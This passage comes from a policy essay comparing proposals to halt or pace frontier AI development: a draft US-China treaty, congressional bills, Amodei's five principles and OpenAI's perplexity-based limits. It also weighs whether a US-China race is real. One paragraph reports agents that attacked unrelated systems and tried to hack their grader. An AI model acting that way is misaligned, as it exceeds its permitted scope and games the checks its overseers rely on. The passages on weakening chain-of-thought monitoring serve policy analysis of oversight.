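Members would also have to register any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and keep it in a declared facility open to inspection. The H100 is an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Members would have 120 days to find these clusters, gather them into declared facilities and submit a register, which they would update at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are, and owners of smaller clusters could keep using their chips remotely after moving them. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Members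 would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to countries outside the treaty.

Scher and colleagues would restrict research because better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on computation. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match what took about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. Single inventions can cause larger drops. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

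The technical body would therefore ban some of the research it considered risky and monitor the rest. Its remit would cover methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. Members could not fund, publish or teach the banned work. Research on medical diagnosis, new drugs or climate models could continue as long as it did not advance general capabilities.

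### Who would enforce it

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the treaty by consensus. Below it, the technical body would keep the registers, coordinate monitoring and propose changes to the limits. Its director could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the Council's approval. Other members could recommend amendments, but only the Council could adopt them. Under the proposal, Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, could accept inspections without formally joining.

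The consensus requirement creates a problem that Scher and colleagues do not resolve. A challenge inspection, meaning a visit to a suspected secret site, would need the Council's consent, so China and the United States could each block inspections at home. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely on their own intelligence services as well. Those services may tell a government that its rival is cheating, but they cannot make the Council act.

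The draft also lets members act individually. Except in emergencies, a member facing a violation would first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, it could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them in a military strike, whether or not the country responsible had joined the treaty. It would have to state publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Members would agree in advance not to retaliate against a measured attack of this kind.

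This resembles the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja defend, but a fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a much clearer red line than theirs. The risk of war between nuclear powers remains, and an agreement not to retaliate would be hardest to trust when it mattered.

A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to disable its covered chips and chipmaking machines or place them under the Council's control. If it then tried to build superintelligence, it could still face an attack. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

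The halt would have no fixed end and might last decades. The proposed conditions for lifting it are that researchers have been solving AI control problems for years and agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. There would also need to be strong protection against misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build the superintelligence. Researchers would have to test their methods mostly on models small enough to be legal, so they would still be partly guessing about much stronger ones. Larger experiments could help if the technical body allowed them, but they would carry some of the risk that the halt is meant to avoid.

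### What its authors concede

Scher and colleagues admit that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to sign such a treaty. They hope that leaders who understood the danger would change their minds, and they outline a gradual approach that starts with joint declarations and confidential exchanges about powerful AI systems, followed later by training limits. This makes the first steps easier, but each year of delay means more chips to find and better algorithms for anyone who cheats.

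Scher and colleagues thought the treaty would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but warned that this might not last. The draft lets people keep running existing models, partly because in August 2025 those models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption already looks weaker. If Amodei is right that AI already helps to build AI, inspectors would have to check what models are doing as well as whether anyone is training new ones. Scher and colleagues expect monitoring models' use to be much harder, and say it might become impossible as models improve.

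They also concede that a research ban would be hard to police. Intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret project, but could miss a few researchers trying a new approach on ordinary computers.

### Costs and risks of a halt

More people would die during a halt lasting decades if better AI could have produced cures sooner. When a member of Congress called for a ban on artificial superintelligence in November 2026, a man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider, because AI-powered research might save him (Tom's Hardware, *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*). Scher and colleagues argue that people could keep today's models and build specialised medical ones during a halt. That would preserve some of the benefit, but they accept that the world would lose the rest. Whether a halt is worth that loss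 depends on the risk of catastrophe, which nobody can measure well.

Another worry is that a treaty meant to prevent a dangerous concentration of power would create one. Two governments would decide which research was legal everywhere, and inspectors would track chips and interview researchers. An authoritarian government could use the same powers against its critics. The treaty's proponents answer that without it, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence, with little public oversight. They suggest narrow legal powers and multilateral control as safeguards. Their argument is persuasive when the alternative is an unregulated race, but less so when the alternative is a plan in which national laws slow developers and courts supervise the regulators.

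The ban on publishing and teaching would heavily burden scientists. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" and defend them only because limits on chips would fail without them. They estimate that top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, so they think it is feasible to monitor the people who matter. They cite as a precedent the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private citizens produced it. American courts have never settled whether that rule violates freedom of speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide.

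Another objection is that the halt could end suddenly, because the draft treaty leaves the world's AI chips in place. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100,000 H100 chips could reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for a training run in under three hours. Passing that limit would not produce a superintelligence, and nobody knows how much more computation one would take, but a government that expelled the inspectors would already have the equipment. If members destroyed the chips and the factories instead, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues keep the chips because they are so useful, and think monitoring and a willingness to enforce the treaty would be enough. They mention a stronger option, in which the United States and China could each permanently shut down the other's chips. Each would then have to trust the other not to do so in an unrelated crisis.

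### Legislators who want a halt

Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced bills in September 2026 that would ban superintelligence in the United States. The bills would also require developers of advanced AI to stop training and modifying models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the ceiling in the draft treaty. People who recklessly broke certain rules could face up to 20 years in prison. Some AI company employees, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team, support the legislation (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), in the Los Angeles Times).

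Defining superintelligence has already proved difficult. In their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar defined it to include any system that matched human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which might describe models already on sale. The bill as introduced covers systems that surpass people in most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

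Sanders and Casar also want an international ban, but their pause would start before China agreed to anything. Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) quotes a speech in which Sanders urged Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did in the 1980s. Casar argues that an American pause would show China that the United States was serious, and that it would slow China directly because Chinese developers train their models on American ones. That could work while the Chinese are copying, but the pause would no longer hold them back once they had caught up. MeriTalk reports that Trump thinks restrictions would help China and calls warnings of catastrophe a "HOAX".

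The day after Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona said that a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence should top the party's agenda from "day 1". She was one of the House bill's original sponsors. The bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so supporters will have to reintroduce them. If Trump vetoed a new version, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him.

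## The case for slowing development without stopping it

Sanders and Casar would make developers stop until a regulator is ready. Supporters of pacing would let developers continue training models, but slowly enough for safety research, testing and legislation to keep up. They think extra time would help even if nobody can secure a halt, and that companies might agree to slow down even if they would never agree to stop.

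In a May 2023 note, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that leading companies could coordinate through a government project or a collective agreement to limit the growth of AI capability, according to Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*. They rejected a halt because it would require something like global surveillance and might still fail.

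Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known how to use the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and hack, so they are more dangerous but also much more worth studying. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the chance of a serious failure. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists other uses he has in mind for the extra time, including more careful day-to-day operations, longer testing and research into what happens inside models.

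Amodei changed his mind in 2026 partly because AI had begun to speed up AI research, and partly because of an incident that summer involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei grants that the damage was minimal, but he worries about a more capable swarm with the same faults. The incident is good evidence that developers could not fully control their existing models, though it gives little indication of how long a fix would take.

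Others in the industry had asked for a slowdown before him. In June, Anthropic called on laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking governments to pace frontier development. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* assesses the letter and finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but less certainty about how far this would speed up capabilities or create severe risks. Its contributors still favour some preparation now, partly because a public backlash might otherwise produce crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

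### Five principles for an American law

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps: evaluators inside companies, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. In a second essay in November, he outlined a US law. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to *AI*, a newsletter post on that essay (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic had already suggested a possible threshold in a June framework. The framework covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

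The first of the five principles would require a company to assess the risks whenever it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, not just when it releases one. The timing matters because a model can help with AI research, or attack somebody's computers, before any customer sees it. The company would also have to disclose serious incidents, and independent auditors would check its assessments. Mowshowitz supports this but doubts that a law could stop a company from writing a report that meets the requirements and reveals little. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law while keeping a separate policy of its own.

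The second principle is mandatory testing, which Amodei also called for in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A bad result could block internal training as well as a release. Much would depend on how bad the result had to be. Anthropic had earlier shared a draft bill with Congress, and the draft leaked. In a list that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, one critic, Nathan Calvin, complained that the draft seemed to create "an enormously high bar" before the government could block anything.

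The third principle would make the embedded evaluators a legal requirement. They could check whether a company's staff follow its stated practices, including during training. A test of the finished model could not show that someone had skipped a safety review or started using the model too early. OpenAI has made the same voluntary commitment as Anthropic, but Mowshowitz writes that evaluators have not received the full access of an employee, because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

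The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines full recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. Amodei calls that "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", in a passage quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). His remedy is the wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build its successor. A qualified agency could extend the wait. He compares this to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

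The wait would limit how often the cycle could repeat. However fast the models worked, a company could complete at most six rounds a year if it waited 60 days each time, or four if it waited 90. The delay hardly matters if a round of research takes a year, but if AI shortens a round to 30 days, the delay makes each one three or four times as long. Researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait, though, and the next improvement might be larger as a result. If the largest data centre keeps doubling its capacity every seven months, it will gain about a third more computing power during a 90-day wait.

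The fifth principle therefore limits capability itself, by letting authorities block a model if its safeguards have not kept up with its capabilities at set thresholds. The authorities would need a way to measure capability, and Parekh notes that Amodei credits OpenAI with proposing one.

### OpenAI's rising limits

Altman and Brockman published their proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Their argument for limits applies even to a perfectly aligned AI, which OpenAI warns might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limit on how far superintelligence may exceed people would rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman expects monitoring and alignment to hold back progress in the near term. After that, he writes, society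 will have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable letting AI become.

Eight days earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had described in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* how the first limit might work. Developers would agree on a level of capability, measured the same way at every company, and on what they must achieve before going past it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which researchers read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Brockman expects this monitoring to become less effective as models do more computation without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Once developers had a replacement, they could go past the first limit and set the next one.

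Pachocki wants the first limit soon because he does not expect alignment and monitoring to improve fast enough to keep up with a sudden burst of progress in AI research. OpenAI saw such a burst in mathematics. It had been giving its models open problems for more than a year when it upgraded to a better model and groundbreaking results began to arrive one after another. Pachocki thinks something similar is conceivable as soon as 2027 in research on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict an enormous body of text. Mathematics may be a poor guide, though. Pachocki acknowledges that AI research relies more on experiments, which take time and chips even when the researcher is very capable.

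### What perplexity measures

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that was not in its training data. The model processes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If a test text has three tokens and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64. The cube root of that is 1/4, and one divided by 1/4 gives a perplexity of 4. This means that the model's uncertainty was, on average, the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would score 2, and a perfect one would score 1.

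OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number. For a text of N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the correct token in position i:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

The two models above would score about 1.39 and 0.69. Pachocki gives approximate figures for several of OpenAI's own models. The third column shows these figures converted to perplexities using natural logarithms.

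| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Hold a fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Reason productively in steps |
| Model behind the mathematics results | 0.76 | 2.1 | Solve open problems |
| Expected later model | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

Better pretraining algorithms weaken a limit on FLOP, such as the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, but a limit on perplexity would account for them because they lower perplexity directly. For this reason, a commentator from the evaluation group METR considers perplexity a much better measure than compute alone, though perhaps not exactly the right one (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Perplexity also remains useful after models have mastered a particular set of test questions.

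Pachocki admits that the score has several faults. Companies train on different data and test on different texts, so their scores are hard to compare. Mint's *Explained* adds that models need to divide the text into tokens the same way. If a developer splits words into smaller pieces, the model gets more easy guesses and its score falls, even though the model hasn't improved. The score also doesn't correspond to any particular task. A regulator could not tell from a score of 0.70 whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and Pachocki does not know what capabilities will appear at that level. OpenAI found the capabilities in the table after it had trained the models.

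The score also doesn't reflect gains made after pretraining. When a model reasons longer before answering, its capability rises drastically but its perplexity stays the same. A company that had reached an agreed limit could keep improving its models by putting all its effort into reasoning, so Pachocki would use other measurements too.

The lowest possible score is unknown because some text is unpredictable. As models approach that floor, the same drop in score means a larger gain in intelligence. If the floor were 0.60, a fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove about a fifth of the avoidable error, while an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of it. If negotiators spaced their thresholds evenly, each step would therefore allow a larger gain in intelligence than the last.

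OpenAI measured these scores on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot repeat the test, a difficulty that Pachocki does not list. Amodei's embedded evaluators could help by running the same secret test inside every company, provided that no company had trained on it.

### How the two plans compare

| | Amodei | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Congress and a government agency | Developers agree on standards, and society decides how far AI may exceed people |
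| Who checks? | Government or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | No checker named |
| What happens to a violator? | Authorities can block training or release, and victims can still sue | No penalty named |
| What binds foreign developers? | No direct rule: export controls, and coordination with China where possible | No rule named |

Amodei's plan is closer to something a legislature could pass. OpenAI's is more precise about what to measure, which was a weakness of its earlier policy work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's June framework for describing preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, far more fully than its thresholds, measurements or assessors. The perplexity proposal partly supplies a measurement, but it still needs assessors.

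The plans are compatible, and Amodei also wants companies to begin voluntarily. Because legislation is slow, he wants them to set common standards while Congress works, with embedded evaluators confirming that each company follows them. Some of that coordination could raise the antitrust problem that *Coordinated Pausing* describes.

Neither plan would directly slow a Chinese company. Amodei estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If China carried on at full speed, the extra year or two he hopes for would use up that lead and more. His plan therefore depends on slowing China too. The Indian Express reports that, besides chip controls, he supports stronger protection against theft and measures against unauthorised distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a better one. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger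 than Amodei estimates, and would worry less about giving up some of it.

### Whether the rules would favour large companies

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025, saying the company was using fear to get regulation that suited it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, repeated the charge after Amodei's second essay. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that when only companies with large legal teams can follow the rules, those companies get to write them and shut out everyone else.

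Amodei's answer, which Lawfare notes he has given repeatedly, is to exempt small companies. Under the June thresholds, the rules would not cover a start-up training a very large model until it passed $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending, when it could afford lawyers to help it comply. The waiting period would also be an odd way for Anthropic to protect a lead, because it would burden the leading company most, forcing it to leave its best research tool idle while others caught up.

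Le Pogam also complains that Amodei explains how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could shut it down. Exempting start-ups does not address this. An agency with power over a handful of companies might favour one of them, or come to depend on them for its staff and its understanding of the technology. State law and liability would make this less harmful. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that a company should remain liable for harm it carelessly causes even if it has followed the rules. But the leaked draft bill would have overridden significant parts of state law, so regulatory capture would be more harmful under a bill like that than under the principles in the essay.

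In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political commentator Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, and he wants more regulation. He worries about companies' influence and objects to letting the industry police itself, especially under the guidance of a company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This objection applies more strongly to OpenAI's shared industry standards than to Amodei's proposed law, under which a government agency could overrule Anthropic too.

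### Whether slowing down is enough

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks pacing is far too weak. He compares the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. Amodei's first essay seemed to him like a proposal to slow to 50 km/h. After Anthropic announced that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using a frontier-advancing model for research on future models, Häggström (2026) revised the proposed speed to 85 km/h, a much smaller slowdown, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

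Amodei supposes that self-improving AI would take six more generations to reach the capabilities he fears, an assumption he considers optimistic. A voluntary wait of 14 days per generation would add only 84 days. The 60 to 90 days he wants in law would add about 12 to 18 months, close to the lower end of the "extra year or two" he says he needs. He calls the 14 days a first small step and says the delay could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days alone could fall behind its rivals with every new model.

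A slowdown might also delay public releases without slowing research much. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but expects research to continue at much the same speed while companies withhold some new capabilities from release. That would reduce misuse by customers but wouldn't stop models from improving their successors inside a company, so Amodei's law covers internal training and use.

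Häggström's comparison also leaves out what a driver can learn by going more slowly. Amodei expects researchers to learn a great deal from each new model, and the thresholds in both plans are supposed to stop developers who haven't learned enough. If he is right, a year of study could make the next step much safer. Scher and colleagues expect the control problem to take far longer to solve, possibly decades. If they are right, a delay of a year or two would mostly postpone the danger.

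Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how the company would learn this, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. If he would, he and the advocates of a halt disagree mainly about what governments can be persuaded to sign. If he wouldn't, they disagree about how dangerous the technology is, and better inspectors or a more willing Chinese government would not resolve that disagreement.

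## The case that the race is exaggerated

Advocates of primacy, deterrence, a halt and pacing mostly assume that the United States and China are racing to build the most powerful AI. Sceptics think this misdescribes China and that repeating it may help make it true.

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) considered the dangers of both race rhetoric and a real race, including developers cutting corners on safety and a greater risk of conflict. It did not call the rhetoric baseless. Companies were already competing for scarce researchers, and China had recently announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

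Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a 2025 paper on the rhetoric and reality of the AI race, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). He argues that the story of a US-China race for dominance began as a fiction and in important ways remains one, because "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win". He accepts that there is a race to AGI, but says it is mostly between American companies. If he is right, Congress could slow most of the race with one law, and fear of China would be a much weaker reason not to.

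### What China is trying to do

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That year China's State Council set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. But the two governments measure leadership differently, Aleksei Turobov (2026) writes in *Beyond the AI arms race*, an essay for Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy. He writes that Washington looks at computing scale, market value and the test scores of the best models, while Beijing looks at how widely public services and industries use AI.

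Chinese policy documents mostly fit this description. Transformer finds no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, which aims to spread AI through the economy. The five-year plan of March 2026 does mention general AI, but only promises to "explore development paths" for it. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a state-led dash to AGI would probably require. In a 2025 article in The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote that most of Beijing's influential advisers did not expect AGI soon and doubted that current methods would be enough.

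The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Transformer gives these statements little weight because Chinese laboratories spend far less than American ones. Zhipu raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. This comparison is weak evidence about Alibaba, which can fund AI from its retail and cloud revenue. American export controls also limit what Chinese companies can buy, so low spending doesn't reliably indicate low ambition. A better reason to doubt the race is that some prominent Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, think AGI will need a body that acts in the physical world. A laboratory that agreed with them could sincerely pursue AGI without trying to match the largest American training runs.

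Much of this evidence comes from a small group of researchers. Besides the Wire China article, Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the paper that Transformer's article summarises. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", also relies partly on his work. But it adds that neither country has imposed the level of secrecy and technology control seen in the nuclear arms race. Chinese developers publish many of their best models. A company hoping to be the sole owner of a decisive technology would be unlikely to give it away, although one that is behind might do so to win users and limit its rivals' profits. These observations cannot rule out a secret government project.

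### Whether there can be only one winner

According to Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*, the Trump administration's plan of July 2025 treated AI like the space race, as a contest with one finish line and one winner. Sceptics reply that most of the economic gains from AI will go to whoever uses it well. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed economies gradually as people found uses for them. Countries that did not invent the electric motor still benefited from using it. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) advises governments to secure a place in international production and fix weak points in their supply of AI, instead of treating another country's progress as a loss.

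A lead may also be hard to keep. Lawfare points out that rivals quickly copy, distil and reverse-engineer AI, so a country that runs ahead often speeds up those behind it. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, finds that open-source models have repeatedly come close to the frontier within months. Most countries can therefore get AI that is good enough for their needs without training a frontier model.

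These are good reasons for Britain or Brazil not to race, but they are less reassuring about the two largest powers, the United States and China. oiip itself describes AI as "genuinely first-past-the-post" for those two, which are competing for global power as well as growth. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis. If AI began to improve itself recursively, the last few years would also be a poor guide to how quickly others could catch up.

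Lawfare also objects that military AI has no finish line. That is true of any arms race, but it undermines the plan to win first and be careful afterwards, because nobody would know when they had won.

Turobov gives a more hopeful reason to look beyond the two powers. He and his colleagues analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including NATO, the African Union and the G20, expecting the bodies to split into rival camps. Instead, they had arrived at similar priorities, such as accountability and data protection, by different methods. Rivalry evidently hasn't stopped governments from wanting many of the same things from AI. But agreeing that citizens should be able to challenge an automated decision is a much smaller concession for a government than giving up its most capable models.

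### A convenient argument against regulation

Testifying to the Senate in 2018 about a political consultancy's misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of what is now Meta, said that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese companies. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, using the rivalry to argue for looser copyright rules, among other things. Lawfare describes advertisements that made the same case for blocking state AI laws.

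Transformer also describes a 2017 episode, first reported by the New Yorker, in which Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official concluded that he was using the claim as a sales pitch.

These examples show that companies have a motive to exaggerate, but not that the threat is imaginary. Legislators should ask for evidence when a company says that a safety test would let China win. Many people who fear China want more regulation, as Amodei does. Companies also draw opposite conclusions about trade. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips from China, while Nvidia, which makes them, argues that America wins by selling its technology abroad. Biden's advisers also seem to have believed what they said. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every private conversation with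 them came back to China. But officials can be sincere and still be mistaken, especially if they get much of their information from companies.

### Three earlier scares

The war scholar Lawrence Freedman argues that domestic pressures can lock states into a competition as firmly as real threats do. His historical chapter is part of the essay collection described in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026). The United States has misjudged a technological rival at least three times since 1939, with very different results.

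The first mistake was about a German atomic bomb. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and refugee physicists in Britain and the United States feared that Hitler would have a bomb first. German officials decided in 1942 that they could not finish one in time to affect the war. They kept a small reactor programme, which never achieved a chain reaction. The United States meanwhile spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project. Late in 1944, Allied investigators found that there was no German bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly all his colleagues stayed, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August 1945. Soviet spies had obtained the design, and the Soviet Union tested a copy in 1949, so the mistaken race with Germany had helped to start an actual race with the Soviet Union.

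In the late 1950s many American officials believed in a "missile gap", thinking that the Soviet Union led in intercontinental missiles and might use them for blackmail or a surprise attack. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, later recalled the belief that Americans "were again in a desperate race with a powerful, totalitarian opponent", in a memoir quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). Official forecasts allowed for as many as 500 Soviet missiles within a few years. But in September 1961 American intelligence concluded from satellite photographs that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers, fewer than the United States. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the gap in 1960 and sped up missile production when he took office. The United States deployed all 1,000 of its Minuteman missiles after this correction. It had other reasons for building them,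 but the scare had created support for a large force. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had built more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

The third scare was about computers. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year government programme to build machines that could reason from stored knowledge and converse in ordinary language. In a widely read book of 1983, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan might come to dominate computing. The project ended in 1992 with specialised machines that few companies wanted, because ordinary computers had become much faster and cheaper. By then the American military had launched its Strategic Computing Initiative, a planned billion-dollar programme to develop machine intelligence. That programme also missed its most ambitious goals, though it helped to advance parallel computing. American companies set up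 a joint research consortium, and in 1984 Congress passed a law that reduced the antitrust risk of such ventures. No lasting arms race followed, and the fear of Japan made it easier for American competitors to work together.

The Americans misjudged each rival in a different way. Germany was not seriously trying to build a bomb. The Soviet Union could build long-range missiles but had built very few, and Japan tried hard to build thinking machines but fell short. Sceptics of the AI race make a claim closest to the German case, that the rival has not really entered the race. The Japanese case fits less well because Chinese companies have already built AI models close to the frontier.

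Three mistakes don't show that such fears are usually wrong. When President Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb in 1950, Soviet physicists were already working on theirs. It was also reasonable to worry about Germany in 1939, when waiting for proof might have meant losing the war. The Bulletin recommends that governments gather as much intelligence as they can on what other states can do and intend, and assess it soberly. That is good advice, but it may not be enough, since the United States learned in 1944 and again in 1961 that it had overestimated its rival, and kept building both times.

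### Ending a race that began by mistake

The best reply to the sceptics is that the leading governments and companies now behave as if they are in a race, whatever their original reasons. Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a congressional commission called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *Against racing to AGI* reports that Altman and Amodei both want democracies to build it first. The American companies' huge spending on data centres fits the same pattern. In a 2026 working paper for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson describes two "barely controlled" races, one among perhaps five companies and the other between the superpowers.

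The evidence for the second race is still lopsided, because most of these statements and nearly all of this money are American. Even the US government has repeatedly relaxed its controls on chip sales to China, which would be odd in a desperate race. But China may start to race because the United States says that it is racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns of this, and there are already signs of the pressure. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the American plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

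In Jervis's stag hunt, hunters do best by cooperating, but each will leave to chase a rabbit if he expects the others to leave. Each country may likewise be racing because it wrongly thinks the other is. If so, accurate information about China could achieve much of what a treaty would. This works best early, because once both sides have built powerful systems, each has a real reason to fear the other, even if the race began with a misunderstanding.

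If the sceptics are right, an American slowdown would be less risky than supporters of primacy believe. A government that doesn't expect superintelligence soon has little reason to race towards it. But a binding limit might still be hard to negotiate, because such a government would also have little reason to accept foreign inspectors.

### Evidence that would settle China's aims

China's total spending on AI is weak evidence of whether it is racing to build ever larger general models. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised one trillion yuan, about $140 billion, over five years to support companies throughout the AI industry, and that money could pay for factory robots as easily as for a frontier model. The share of the country's computing power that goes to training such models, rather than to serving customers, would be better evidence. The sceptics would have a stronger case if most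 of it served customers even when laboratories could get more chips. If laboratories instead put each new supply of chips into larger training runs, that would suggest their spending has been low so far because chips were scarce.

How laboratories use their best researchers and models is better evidence of their aims than a chief executive's talk about AGI, which may only be meant to impress investors. A large effort to automate AI research would be the strongest sign that they are racing to build superintelligence. Another sign would be a state directing several companies to pool their chips, particularly if those companies also stopped publishing their best models. Steady publication and a focus on cheap, widely used products would be evidence against this. Outsiders can see what a company publishes, but would need inside information to see how it divides its researchers and chips.

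## When racing pays and when restraint pays in formal models

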